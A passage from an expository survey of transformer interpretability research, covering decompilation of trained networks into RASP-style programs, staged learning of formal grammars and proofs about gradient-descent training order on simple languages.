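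- a is legal if the share of a minus the share of b is less than four times the share of BOS.
- b is legal if the share of a is greater than the share of b.
- The string may end if the two shares are equal.

Here the difference is 1/4, which is above zero and below 4/4, so a and b are legal and the string cannot end yet. After `BOS a a a a` the difference is 4/5, which is four times the BOS share of 1/5, so another a is illegal. BOS occurs exactly once, so dividing the difference by its share gives the depth. This is the averaging method of Bhattamishra and colleagues with a depth limit added.

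The program ignores the order of the symbols, so after `BOS b a` it would allow the string to end, although the string is invalid. The network trained only on valid strings, where counts are enough to find the legal next symbols, so the program can predict those symbols but can't recognise the language.

In the copying task, the network reads a string without repeated symbols, such as `BOS 7 3 9 SEP`, and must write `7 3 9` and an end marker. Leaving out the special treatment of markers, the extracted program is:

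```
s1         = select(q=pos, k=pos, op=(k==q-1))
a1         = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
s2         = select(q=token, k=a1, op=(k==q))
a2         = aggregate(s=s2, v=token)
logits1    = project(inp=a2, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits1 + bias)
```

The first two lines store the previous symbol at each position, so if 3 follows 7 in the input, the position of the 3 stores a 7. When the network has just written 7, the third line finds that position, the fourth fetches the symbol there, which is 3, and the fifth makes 3 the prediction. The bias favours the end marker when no other symbol has a high score.

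The second attention step is an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current symbol and copies the symbol that followed. Interpretability researchers had already found such heads in language models, and theorists had proposed this program for copying. The pipeline produced the program automatically, and every operation in it matched a primitive.

Trained networks can also depend on parts that the textbook version lacks. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) examines five-layer transformers on a harder task that chains two such lookups. In one transformer, a search for the necessary parts found the four expected units and three helpers. Removing the helpers lowered the isolated circuit's accuracy from about 92% to 59%.

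The sorting program finds the next larger number at each step, which it can do because the network outputs the sorted numbers one at a time. Weiss and colleagues' RASP program instead counts smaller symbols. On the input 10, 15, 4, 9, after the network outputs 4, its attention goes mainly to 9, the smallest number above 4. The feedforward layer then selects the number with the most attention. After 15, no larger number remains, so attention spreads out and the feedforward layer produces the end marker.

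### Which networks decompiled

Huang and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested length generalisation on strings of 51 to 150. They started each training string at a random position so that the later position vectors were also trained. They counted a decompilation as successful if some program matched the network on at least 90% of random strings of up to 150 symbols, where a match means the same prediction at every graded position. They then selected the shortest program that met this threshold.

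Networks generalised on eight of the 11 algorithmic tasks, and all eight tasks yielded a program. The other three, parity, binary addition and copying with repeated symbols, did not. For finding the most frequent symbol, a one-layer and a four-layer network both came down to essentially the same three-line program, from 56 and 16,201,616 lines. These are the results for the formal languages:

| Outcome | Languages |
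|---|---|
| Generalised and decompiled (9) | 1\*; (10)\*; 0\*1\*0\*1\*; (aa)\*; brackets of depth 2, 4 and 12; a's, b's, c's, d's and e's in that order; strings with one d, only a's and b's before it and only b's and c's after it |
| Generalised but not decompiled (5) | No three 0s in a row; brackets of depth 3; (aaaa)\*; (abab)\*; strings over 0, 1 and 2 whose last symbol other than 2 is 0 |
| Neither (3) | Even length with an even number of 1s; difference between the numbers of 0s and 1s divisible by 3; no odd run of 1s followed by an odd run of 0s |

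Three of the nine successes use no attention. For 1\*, the program always gives the same answer, because a valid string can always either continue with another 1 or end. For (10)\* and the language of a's to e's in order, the programs only look up the current symbol. These three programs are correct, but they are weak evidence that the method can recover an algorithm.

The results also describe the best networks that Huang and colleagues could find. For each task they tried many combinations of depth, width, number of heads and training settings, and kept the network that generalised best. On the eight algorithmic tasks, they also trained ten networks per task that differed only in their random seed:

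| Task | Generalised, out of 10 | Decompiled, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent symbol | 10 | 10 |
| Most frequent bit | 10 | 10 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 |
| Copying, no repeated symbols | 7 | 7 |
| Copying backwards, no repeated symbols | 8 | 9 |
| Copying, no repeated pairs | 10 | 7 |
| Counting from one number to another | 1 | 1 |
| Most frequent bit in three interleaved strings | 0 | 2 |

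Decompiling and generalising are strongly linked, as the length-generalisation conjecture would suggest, but at least three networks decompiled without generalising and at least three did the reverse.

The networks for the six tasks without generalisation are a poor sample of networks that learned shortcuts. The addition network got only 50% of strings right even at the training lengths, and the network for the language with differences divisible by 3 got 68%. The network for the language about odd runs reached 88.3% on the longest strings, just short of the 90% that counted as generalising.

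A better comparison uses six networks that were at least 99.4% accurate on strings up to length 50 but failed on long ones. When Huang and colleagues required the program to match the network only up to length 50, they could decompile three of the six. The other three still had a match of nearly zero after linearisation. So some of the original failures happened because the program also had to reproduce the network's erratic behaviour on long strings. Huang and colleagues reply that a program that matches the network only on short strings cannot explain why the network fails on long ones.

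### The 90% threshold

Huang and colleagues say they chose the 90% threshold by common sense. It is strict for tasks with long outputs. If a string has 100 graded positions and errors are independent, matching 90% of strings requires matching about 99.9% of positions. The threshold is much easier to meet for tasks such as finding the most frequent bit, where only one position is graded and a random guess would match half the time.

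Even a strict 90% match can leave one string in ten unexplained, and random strings may miss rare cases like the run of seven 4s that exposed a faulty Transformer Program. The last steps of the pipeline can also lower the match. One program for interleaved strings fell from 92% to 80% when primitives replaced its learned parts, and one for counting fell from 94% to 86%. Each task had another program that stayed above 90%.

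### Does the network run the extracted program?

Matching a program to a network compares only their outputs, so any correct program would match a network that is almost always right. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) gives a small example with two RASP programs that detect an a followed by a b. One applies a joint rule to the pair, and the other checks separately whether the previous symbol is a and the current one is b. The networks that Tracr compiled from them agreed at all 98 positions across the strings of up to four symbols.

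The better evidence is that the extracted program comes from the network's own weights. But the pipeline also trains new parts: the constants behind closed gates, the substitutes for layer normalisation and the split feedforward layers. When it simplifies matrices that have no primitive, it trains them on the correct answers to the task, not on the network's outputs. This could move a program away from the network's algorithm and towards the right one.

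*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) raises a related objection to pruning with gates. Some of its pruned graphs looked easy to interpret but did not reflect the model's mechanism, and they often did much better on the task than the model. To address this, the paper also prunes with adversarial masks, which are optimized to disturb the supposedly irrelevant parts in the ways that change the output most. It argues that the problem probably affects much of the work on finding subnetworks. Huang and colleagues' pruning has no adversarial step, so the objection applies in principle, but nobody seems to have tested it on their programs.

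The five failures partly answer this concern. If the retrained parts were flexible enough to produce a correct program for any network, decompilation should have worked for all 14 languages. It did not, so the original weights constrain the result.

Interchange interventions would test the intermediate steps directly. In the copying example, the positions of 3 and 9 store the previous symbols, 7 and 3. If the program is correct, swapping these stored values should make the network write 9 instead of 3 after it writes 7. Researchers could also test the pipeline on networks compiled from known programs, including the two ab detectors. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) argues that networks with known circuits are the clearest source of correct answers for checking such methods.

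### What a failed decompilation means

Huang and colleagues generally treat a failure as a finding about the network, but they accept that the method could miss a short program when layer normalisation is hard to linearise or a feedforward layer cannot be split. They say this appears to be uncommon. It happened in five of the 14 networks that generalised on the formal languages, each time because of linearisation.

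The depth-3 bracket language shows that a failed decompilation does not rule out a short program. Changing the 4 to a 3 in the rules for depth 4 gives a correct program for depth 3. The depth-3 network got every test string right, so this program would match it on all of them. It is unknown whether the network computes its answers this way. Huang and colleagues also pruned the networks that failed linearisation with their original layer normalisation in place, and most still needed a relatively large share of their connections. This suggests a more complicated computation, but the computation could also be simple and use layer normalisation in a way D-RASP has no operation for.

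C-RASP has no program for the language in which the last symbol other than 2 is 0, and Huang and colleagues regard the failed decompilation as consistent with that. But the network was 100% accurate on strings of up to 150 symbols, which is unexpected given the theory. The researchers suggest that their test strings may have been too easy.

### Position vectors

The method requires a learned vector for each absolute position, which most current language models do not use. Huang and colleagues chose this design because the theory of length generalisation is most developed for it and much interpretability research uses GPT-2. They add that the design includes networks without position information as a special case, and many of their programs never use `pos`.

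This is a fair defence for a study of formal languages, but the four-selector translation doesn't apply directly to other designs. Rotary encodings, for example, rotate the query and key vectors by an angle that depends on position. The score for a pair of symbols then changes with the distance between them, so a single matrix of symbol pairs would no longer be enough.

Absolute positions also limit how general an extracted program is. The vectors in `pos` have one entry for each position the network can handle, so a matrix without a named primitive is a finite table. In the program for (aa)\*, attention retrieves the position of BOS, and the feedforward layer compares it with the current position. The score for ending the string correctly alternates between positive and negative. No primitive matched this function, so a person has to infer the rule "an even distance from BOS" from the values.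 The program does not extend that rule to unseen positions.

### Programs and circuits

The first round of pruning is ordinary circuit discovery. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes the usual workflow, in which researchers collect examples of a task, score the edges of the network's graph, and keep the smallest set of top-scoring edges that preserves the behaviour to a chosen level, generally at least 80%. The resulting circuit shows which connections matter but not what they compute.

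In a circuit, an edge from one head to another may carry information about symbols, positions and earlier heads at once. In the later steps of decompilation, the D-RASP translation separates this information into different variables and expresses each operation in terms of symbols or positions where it can. A researcher can then read an instruction such as "find the position whose previous symbol matches", predict what it will do on a new string, and find inputs on which it should fail, such as a string with a repeated symbol.

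Both approaches depend on the chosen examples. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* points out that the usual workflow assumes a single mechanism per task. Decompilation is also meant to find one program that covers all the strings. If a network uses one method for short strings and another for long ones, the program has to contain both, which makes it longer and harder to read.

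### Later methods

Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to have a short RASP program but may contain short subprograms. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) uses a language model to write Python programs that predict the attention patterns of individual heads in pretrained models. Fewer than 1,000 programs reproduced the patterns in GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama-3B with a median overlap of up to 70%. Replacing a quarter of the heads with programs raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by as little as 16% on average. These programs describe where a head attends but don't explain how the model computes that pattern from its weights.

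Chen, Zhang and Feng (2026), in *Latent Assembly*, look for operations that a model reuses across tasks. In one experiment, a model reads a table of people and must select a record and then load one of its fields. They inserted activations from a prompt that asked for Alice's job into a prompt with a different table that asked for Bob's city. Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-4-12B always answered with Alice's city from the second table, and Llama-3.1-8B did so 83% of the time. The inserted activations therefore specified which record to read, and the rest of the model supplied the field and its value. The experiment tests an intermediate value directly but covers two steps of a structured task, whereas a D-RASP program covers the network's whole computation.

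Language models can also do the decompiling. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra the weights of a small network that plays the video game Breakout. Without running the network, each model wrote a Python program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. But Astra had written that network's weights itself, from a strategy it had designed, and only 815 of the 20,486 weights were nonzero. When Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three new games, Astra worked out from the weights where objects were on the board but mostly missed how the games worked.

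## Following the learned program through training

Decompilation and the other methods covered so far describe a finished network. Researchers can also apply them to checkpoints from training to find out which parts of a program appear first and whether the network used a different program earlier. Lu and colleagues did this for binary increment using alignment scores.

The loss curve is not enough to answer these questions, because it averages over all strings and doesn't show how the network computes its answers. Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2026), in *Unraveling Syntax*, trained a small transformer on nested parentheses until its loss was very low. Its predictions stayed accurate on longer contexts at the same nesting depth, but got steadily worse as the nesting got deeper. Deeply nested strings are so rare in the training distribution that these errors hardly affected the loss.

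A researcher who wants to follow a program through training can work like this:

1. Before training, calculate the loss of each simpler rule the network might use along the way, such as one that looks only at the previous symbol. A plateau at one of these values is then a clue to the rule.
2. Save checkpoints at steps that grow by a constant factor, because later stages can take hundreds of times longer than earlier ones.
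3. Train new probes or alignment maps at every checkpoint, with the same settings and strings. The direction that stores a variable can move during training, so an old probe may fail although the variable is still there.
4. Score each variable, position and type of string separately.
5. Repeat the interventions on both sides of a change, since a variable may become decodable before the network uses it.
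6. Plot every run by itself. If several runs improve suddenly but at different times, their average improves gradually.

### The inside-outside algorithm

Context-free grammars are a good test case because they have several levels of hidden structure, which a network could learn in different orders. Such a grammar has rules that replace one hidden symbol with a string of other symbols, until only visible symbols remain. The rules used for a sentence form a tree. (The Dyck languages all have grammars of this kind.) In a probabilistic grammar, each rule also has a probability:

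```
Sentence  → Subject Predicate   1
Subject   → fruit               0.75
Subject   → fruit flies         0.25
Predicate → buzz                0.6
Predicate → swarm               0.2
Predicate → flies past          0.2
```

Suppose a three-word sentence starts with "fruit flies" and the last word is missing. The inside-outside algorithm takes two passes to find the probability of each possible last word.

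The inside pass works upwards from the words, calculating the probability that each hidden symbol produces each stretch of words. For example, the symbol Subject produces "fruit" with probability 0.75 and "fruit flies" with probability 0.25.

The outside pass works down from the whole sentence. For every stretch and symbol, it calculates the probability of the words outside the stretch, given that the symbol fills the gap. If Predicate covers only the missing word, the Subject must be "fruit flies", which gives 0.25. If Predicate covers the last two words, the Subject is "fruit", which gives 0.75. One level further down, the algorithm multiplies by the probabilities of the Predicate rules:

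- buzz: 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15
- swarm: 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05
- past: 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15

These add up to 0.35, so the probabilities are 43% for "buzz", 14% for "swarm" and 43% for "past".

The outside pass also removes readings that fit part of the sentence but not the whole. In the complete sentence "fruit flies buzz", the inside pass lists "fruit" as a possible Subject. But no Predicate produces "flies buzz", so the outside probability of this reading is zero. For longer sentences, the algorithm stores and reuses the result for each stretch of words instead of listing every possible tree. If the grammar is known, no method predicts the missing word better than this one.

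Earlier studies found signs of this algorithm in trained models. According to Cagnetta and Wyart's *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired* (2024), Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues found operations resembling known parsing algorithms in transformers similar to BERT, and proved these algorithms optimal for filling in hidden words (*Do Transformers Parse While Predicting the Masked Word?*, 2023). Allen-Zhu and Li's *Physics of Language Models* (2023) found attention patterns that resemble the reuse of stored results. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Allen-Zhu and Li show how training produced the computation. Cagnetta and Wyart also point out that when the data fit both a hierarchical and a non-hierarchical explanation, transformers do not consistently learn the hierarchical one.

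### Plateaus calculated in advance

In *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, Parley (2026) followed the computation through training. The grammar came from a family that Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026) introduced in *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, designed so that tree shapes vary but the grammar's statistics can still be calculated. Each level has eight symbols. Each symbol has two randomly drawn rules that turn it into a pair of symbols from the next level and 16 that turn it into a triple. After three levels, a sentence has 8 to 27 visible symbols and its tree has one of 1,872 shapes. The shape with only three-way branches already allows about 10¹⁶ sentences, far too many to memorise.

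The networks had 6 or 12 layers and had to predict only the last symbol. In training, two-way and three-way branches were equally likely. The test sentences had only three-way branches, a shape found in about one in 8,192 training sentences. Parley also trained networks on this shape alone.

The loss fell in steps, and Parley could calculate the height of each plateau. The first occurs when the network uses only the two symbols before the missing one. If the last three symbols are a, b and c, either a single three-way rule produced all of them, or a two-way rule produced b and c while a belongs to another part of the tree.

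After a given a and b, on average two of the eight symbols complete a three-way rule and two complete a two-way rule that starts with b. A network that cannot determine which kind of rule applies has about four candidates, which gives a loss of ln 4, or 1.39. Sometimes the same symbol completes both kinds of rule, which makes it twice as likely as the others and lowers the average loss by ¼ ln 2, or 0.17. The predicted plateau is therefore at 1.21.

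To improve on this, the network has to detect that the last rule was three-way. It can do so when the preceding three symbols also form a valid triple, because two valid triples in a row are rarely a coincidence. Two candidates then remain, which gives a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69.

Both values come from assuming that the number of candidates is always close to its average. Parley reports that the formula for the first plateau is already accurate for this grammar, but the assumption is rough when the average is only two. Without the assumption, the same equations give about 1.31 and 0.91.

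For the later plateaus, Parley ran the inside-outside algorithm with only the lower levels of the grammar filled in. Linear probes then tested whether each stage came with the hidden symbol it needs:

| Stage | Checkpoint | What the network can use | Hidden symbol that becomes decodable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Step 1,024 | The two symbols before the missing one | None needed |
| 1b | Step 16,384 | Also whether the previous triple is valid | Parent of the second-last triple |
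| 2 | Step 262,144 | Rules of the lowest two levels | Parent of the third-last triple |
| 3 | Step 2,097,152 | Rules of all three levels | Symbol above the first nine visible symbols |

The probe results matched the stages well and also showed which layers did the computation. Early in training, only the first few layers improved the prediction. By the end, the probe could read the most abstract hidden symbol from the middle layer onwards, and the prediction of the last symbol improved gradually through the second half of the network. One would expect this if the first half performs an inside pass and the second half an outside pass.

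The networks that saw only one tree shape worked differently. Three layers were enough for them, and the best prediction for stage n could be decoded after layer n. On varied trees, three-layer networks never reached the final loss, even with wider vectors and about ten million training steps. The calculated loss at stage 2 is practically the same for both kinds of training, so networks on that plateau can run different programs without a noticeable difference in loss.

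This is good evidence about which information is present at each stage, but weaker evidence that the model runs the inside-outside algorithm, because Parley used probes and no interventions. Parley also probed only one checkpoint per stage, and it would take more checkpoints around each drop in the loss to tell whether a hidden symbol became decodable before the drop or at the same time. To test the algorithm, a researcher could swap the activations that encode a triple's parent between two sentences and check whether the prediction changes as the outside pass requires.

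### Stages or parallel learning

Parley's explanation of the stages builds on Cagnetta and Wyart, who studied grammars with a single tree shape. The higher up the tree two symbols have their common ancestor, the more weakly they correlate, and a small training set cannot distinguish a weak correlation from chance. Cagnetta and Wyart calculate that the number of examples needed to detect a correlation through an ancestor at level ℓ is proportional to

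v · m^(2ℓ−1)

where v is the number of symbols per level and m is the number of rules per symbol. For one of their grammars, with 32 symbols per level and eight rules per symbol, their formulas give about 340, 22,000 and 1.4 million examples for the three levels. When they trained transformers on larger and larger datasets, the test loss fell in steps, as predicted.

Schulz and colleagues found something different. They divide a grammar into subgrammars, each containing everything that one hidden symbol can produce. In the fruit-fly grammar, Subject and Predicate each have one. They prove that the network's excess loss, meaning its loss above the lowest possible value, is a sum over the subgrammars. If the network treats a subgrammar the same way wherever it occurs, the sum is

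D(grammar) = Σᵢ pᵢ D(subgrammar i)

where D is the excess loss and pᵢ is the probability that subgrammar i occurs. In their small transformers, all the terms fell together throughout training.

The formula does not explain this, because a sum can also fall one term at a time. Schulz and colleagues prove parallel learning only for the case where an update that improves one subgrammar never harms another. They believe their networks meet this condition but have not tested it.

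They also note that their grammars can be recursive, unlike Cagnetta and Wyart's, and that their networks predict every symbol instead of only the last. (*Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025) also uses the last-symbol task.) Averaging over all positions could hide steps that are visible at one position.

The two groups also divide the grammar differently. Cagnetta and Wyart's stages are defined by how much context the network uses to predict one symbol, while many of Schulz and colleagues' subgrammars generate separate parts of a sentence, such as Subject and Predicate. A network could learn both parts at the same time and still learn to use nearby words before distant ones within each. This cannot fully explain why the results differ, because Schulz and colleagues also trained on a grammar with nested subgrammars.

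*Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages* (Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta, 2026) tests whether the grammar itself accounts for the difference. In each four-symbol sentence, a root produces two hidden symbols, each of which produces two visible ones. A two-layer transformer predicts the fourth visible symbol from the first three. A parameter β controls how a symbol's probability is spread over its rules. In a dense grammar, the number of rules that matter for each symbol grows with the vocabulary size V, while in a sparse one only a handful matter.

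On dense grammars, the network first learned to predict the fourth symbol from the third, which has the same parent. The loss then stayed on a plateau for about a thousand times as long before the network began to use the first two symbols. On sparse grammars, it learned to use all three symbols in a single drop. The table shows how the training time grew with vocabulary size:

| Grammar | Using the third symbol | Using all three symbols |
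|---|---|---|
| Dense (β = 1.2) | V to the power 1.00 ± 0.02 | V to the power 3.04 ± 0.34 |
| In between (β = 2) | V to the power 0.73 ± 0.04 | V to the power 2.06 ± 0.37 |
| Sparse (β = 6) | one drop for both: V to the power 0.44 ± 0.03 | |

Doubling the vocabulary of a dense grammar therefore makes the first stage about twice as long and the second about eight times as long. The exponents depend on how one measures the time. The first exponent rises to 1.45 if the stage counts as finished when 10% of the loss remains rather than 50%.

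Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta derive exponents of 1 for dense grammars and ½ for sparse ones from a simpler model, a table with one score for each pair of neighbouring symbols. They trained with Adam, which divides each update by the typical size of the gradient, so learning speed depends on the signal-to-noise ratio. In a sparse grammar, a score gets a useful update only when its first symbol occurs, which happens in about 1/V of the examples. This weakens the signal by a factor of V but the noise only by √V, so learning takes about √V times as long.

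In a dense grammar, weaker correlations give a weaker signal, but the scores also don't have to move as far. These effects cancel, so the time needed is proportional to V. Plain gradient descent would give V for sparse grammars and V² for dense ones, so the exponents depend on the training method as well as the language. The derivation does not cover the second stage, and the transformers' batches were too large for it to apply strictly to sparse grammars.

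The same network learned either in stages or all at once depending only on the grammar, so neither pattern is a general law. These results also fit the earlier findings. The grammars of Parley and of Cagnetta and Wyart allow a quarter of all possible combinations, which is fairly dense. In two of Schulz and colleagues' grammars, the start symbol has only one rule or three.

But they do not settle the disagreement, because Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta also trained networks to predict only the last symbol, used grammars without recursion, and measured the levels above one symbol rather than subgrammars side by side. The missing experiment is to train a network to predict every symbol in strings from a dense grammar and plot the loss separately for each position and subgrammar.

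A single drop may also mean that the network learned a different kind of program. On sparse grammars, one-layer transformers did as well as two-layer ones, which suggests that the network did not need to work out the hidden symbols first. At β = 2, one-layer networks stalled above the lowest possible loss.

Transformers can also learn in stages when the task involves no tree. In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026), transformers trained on a task that required several attention patterns learned them one by one, in order of statistical importance. All the heads first focused on the most important pattern and specialised later.

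### A percolation model of sudden learning

When a network suddenly gets better at a task, it may have just learned a structure that the task depends on. In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) looked for such structures in a language that combines a grammar with rules about meaning. For example, a man can walk but a telephone cannot. The language has 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided equally into ten classes. The transformer learned to write sentences, to unscramble them and to build them from given words.

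After about 100 training iterations, most of the network's sentences were grammatical. At around 1,000, it abruptly learned which subjects, verbs and objects go together, and soon afterwards it got better at unscrambling sentences. It began to learn which descriptions fit which entities only much later. Lubana and colleagues estimate that memorised pairs could explain a score of at most 20% on these descriptions. The network reached 30% to 35%, so it must have inferred some pairs it had never seen.

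They explain this last change with percolation, the sudden appearance of one large connected cluster as links are added to a network at random. Each entity and each property is a point, and each pair in the training data is a link. If the data contain "man walks", "lawyer walks" and "man is tall", a path connects "lawyer" to "tall", and the network could infer that a lawyer can be tall. With E entities and K properties, a large cluster appears at about √(E·K) links. One class here has 90 entities and 1,800 properties, so its large cluster appears when the data contain about 400 of the 162,000 possible pairs.

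The change came later in proportion to √K, where K is the number of properties, as the model predicts. This tests how the timing scales with K, but not the exact iteration at which the change happens. A network that generalises by following links should show the same scaling, but this behavioural evidence does not reveal how the network represents the classes. Unscrambling followed a different pattern, which Lubana and colleagues cannot explain. Its improvement came later in proportion to K^1.5, and the exponent rose to almost 2 when they doubled the number of entities.

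### Merging states

Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, trained a recurrent network to compute parity on all bit strings of up to 10 symbols. They extracted an automaton after every pass through the data, treating each distinct state vector as one of its states.

At first, the automaton had few states and random outputs. It then grew into a tree with a separate state for every training string, which amounts to memorising the data. The states began to merge just as the training loss reached zero. Once enough states had merged that every transition led to an existing state, the network generalised to all lengths at once, and it stayed correct on strings of up to 10,000 symbols. The final automaton still had many redundant states, but a standard minimisation algorithm reduced it to the two-state parity machine.

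Van Rossem and Saxe explain the merging by continuity. Suppose two strings should produce the same outputs whatever symbols follow, and their vectors are close together, but only one gives the right output. Moving the other vector towards that one then quickly reduces the error. The theory predicts that only states with the same future outputs merge, and all 103,460 merged pairs met this condition. Merging also requires enough data and small initial weights.

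The evidence for transformers is much thinner. Van Rossem and Saxe trained a one-layer transformer on modular subtraction rather than parity and found no clear merging in its hidden vectors, although its attention patterns first split into many distinct states and then merged. A recurrent network applies the same update after every symbol, so a merged state leads back to states the network already has and the automaton can run forever. A transformer has no such update, and van Rossem and Saxe leave open how merged attention patterns could produce an algorithm.

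### Clustering heads and loss spikes

In *A Visual Case Study of the Training Dynamics in Neural Networks*, Odonnat, Bouaziz and Cabannes (2024) trained a small transformer whose vectors have only two coordinates, so they could plot every vector as a point and make videos of training. The network reads 12 symbols and must add up the first five, modulo 2 or 3. With modulo 2, the task is parity on the first five bits.

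Ideally, the vectors for the seven irrelevant positions would collapse into one point and those for the five relevant positions into another. Attention could then ignore the first group and treat the positions in the second as interchangeable, so strings with the same symbols in those five positions, in any order, would end up at the same point. The feedforward layer would only have to assign an answer to each point. *A Mechanistic Study of Transformers Training Dynamics*, a later version of the study presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, calls attention circuits that group inputs this way "clustering heads" and finds that they form during ordinary training. In the first phase of training, the network formed its representations, and in the second it fitted the classifier that reads them.

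The loss sometimes spiked during training. The study traces these spikes to the high curvature of the normalisation layers. When a vector is short, a small change in the weights can greatly change the direction of its normalised version. A spike therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the network has switched to another program. Researchers can check by comparing the clusters at checkpoints before and after the spike.

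## Proving how gradient descent reaches a program

Checkpoints show the order in which one network learned its parts, but not whether it could have learned them in another order or whether the next run will follow the same one. A theorem about training can answer both questions, because it covers every run that meets its assumptions and can show that some ways of training never work.

Proving how gradient descent reaches a program requires heavy simplification. All the weights of a transformer change at once, and the gradient for each depends on the others, so the equations are hard to solve even for one layer. Researchers therefore merge several matrices into one, start the weights at zero instead of at random values, and often use the average gradient over all possible strings instead of a sample. They also choose very simple languages.

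### One head learning "contains s"

Han and Ghoshdastidar's network for "contains s" is about as small as a transformer can be. For an alphabet of d symbols it has 2d trainable numbers, an attention weight αᵢ and an output weight βᵢ for each symbol i. If symbol i occurs Cᵢ times in a word, its total share of the attention is

γᵢ = Cᵢ exp(αᵢ) / Σⱼ Cⱼ exp(αⱼ)

and the output is

f = Σᵢ βᵢ γᵢ − 1

The target is +1 for words that contain s and −1 for the rest, and training minimises the squared error.

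If the word is 1 2 2 3, s = 3, and β is 2 for s and 0 for the other symbols, uniform attention gives 2 × 1/4 − 1 = −0.5, which has the wrong sign. Raising the attention weight for s to ln 27 gives 2 × 27/30 − 1 = 0.8. So the output weights have to distinguish s from the other symbols, and the attention weights have to keep those symbols from diluting its contribution.

Han and Ghoshdastidar compared ways of training the two sets of weights separately, and proved four results:

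- Training only the attention weights fails.
- Training only the output weights fails.
- Starting from uniform attention, one gradient step on the attention weights followed by full training of the output weights fails.
- One step on the output weights, then one on the attention weights, then further training of the output weights succeeds for every s.

Here "fails" means that for at least one choice of s, the loss stays above a fixed positive number however long training lasts.

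The first result can be proved for any fixed output weights by considering the symbol s with the lowest weight, βₛ. The network accepts a word when the attention-weighted average of its symbols' output weights is at least 1. If βₛ is at least 1, every average is too, so the network accepts every word. If βₛ is below 1, the network misclassifies either a given word without s or the same word with s inserted, whatever the attention weights. If the original word's average is at least 1, the network wrongly accepts it. If the average is below 1, inserting s cannot raise it to 1, so the network wrongly rejects the longer word.

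The second and third results are weaker than they sound, because they depend on the squared error. With uniform attention and an output weight of 1,000 on s, the network correctly classifies every word of fewer than 1,000 symbols. But for the one-symbol word "3" it outputs 999 instead of 1, which makes the squared error very large. So these two theorems show only that the network could not both classify words correctly and keep its outputs close to +1 and −1.

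More heads can help. With d heads, each permanently fixed on a different symbol, training only the output weights is enough. Han and Ghoshdastidar prove that a number of heads proportional to √d can be too few if the output weights stay below a certain size.

### Why the output weights have to move first

For a single word, a small increase in αᵢ changes the output at the rate

γᵢ × (βᵢ − Σⱼ βⱼ γⱼ)

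The bracket is the difference between the output weight of symbol i and the word's average. If all the output weights are equal, the bracket is zero for every symbol, so the attention weights get no gradient.

Unequal output weights help only if they depend on s. Han and Ghoshdastidar show that if training starts from the same output weights for every possible target, the gradients on the d target symbols sum to zero, so for at least one target the attention step does not raise the attention on s.

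One step on the output weights fixes this. With all weights at zero, the output is −1 for every word. This is correct for words without s, so only words with s contribute to the gradient, and each symbol's output weight rises in proportion to its average share of those words. With ten symbols, s makes up on average 20% of a word that contains it, and each other symbol about 9%. A step of size 1 therefore raises βₛ to 0.20 and the others to 0.09.

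Now the attention weights get a useful gradient. In 1 2 2 3, the average output weight is about 0.12, with s above it and 1 and 2 below it. The output is too low, so gradient descent moves attention towards s and away from the others. The last phase brings βₛ close to 2 and the other output weights close to 0.

The theorem guarantees a small average loss over random words of any length, but not a correct answer for every word. For ten symbols and a loss of at most 0.01, it guarantees an attention advantage for s of at least ln 8,000. A single s can then outweigh about 8,000 other symbols, while the average training word has nine.

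With a finite training set, on the order of d ln d + (ln d)/ε words are enough for a loss of at most ε, if the last phase uses fresh words. Han and Ghoshdastidar don't know whether this many are necessary. Their experiments don't test the bound closely, since they used 12,500 training words for 50 symbols, where d ln d is about 200.

### The same orders on other tasks

They also tried these training plans on other tasks, alongside ordinary joint training, which updates all the weights at every step. The table shows average test accuracy over 50 runs:

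| Training plan | Contains s | Contains s or t | Contains s and t | Even pairs | Recall from context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Attention only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Output only | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Attention, output | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Output, attention | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
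| Output, attention, output | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The recall task is a version of one-hop induction. On a sixth task, a regression problem in which only one position matters, the three-phase plan again matched joint training and the shorter plans did much worse. The scores for even pairs do not measure generalisation, because the training and test sets were the same 2,046 strings.

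Joint training on "contains s" followed a similar order. The output weights separated first, attention began to move noticeably around step 31, and by step 127 it was nearly all on s. But the three-phase plan replaces this gradual change with a single step 500 times the usual size. The proof shows that the order works, but Han and Ghoshdastidar acknowledge that the proof cannot explain details of joint training, such as why the output weight on s overshoots before it settles.

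"Contains s and t" is the exception. One head cannot express this language, so its model has four, with random starting weights. Some heads' output weights may favour s or t by chance, which gives their attention a useful gradient from the start. Training attention alone worked as well as the three-phase plan, although only joint training reliably got two heads to attend to the two different symbols. Ordinary transformers also have several heads and random starting weights, so for them "output first" is only a tendency and has to be checked.

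### Even pairs

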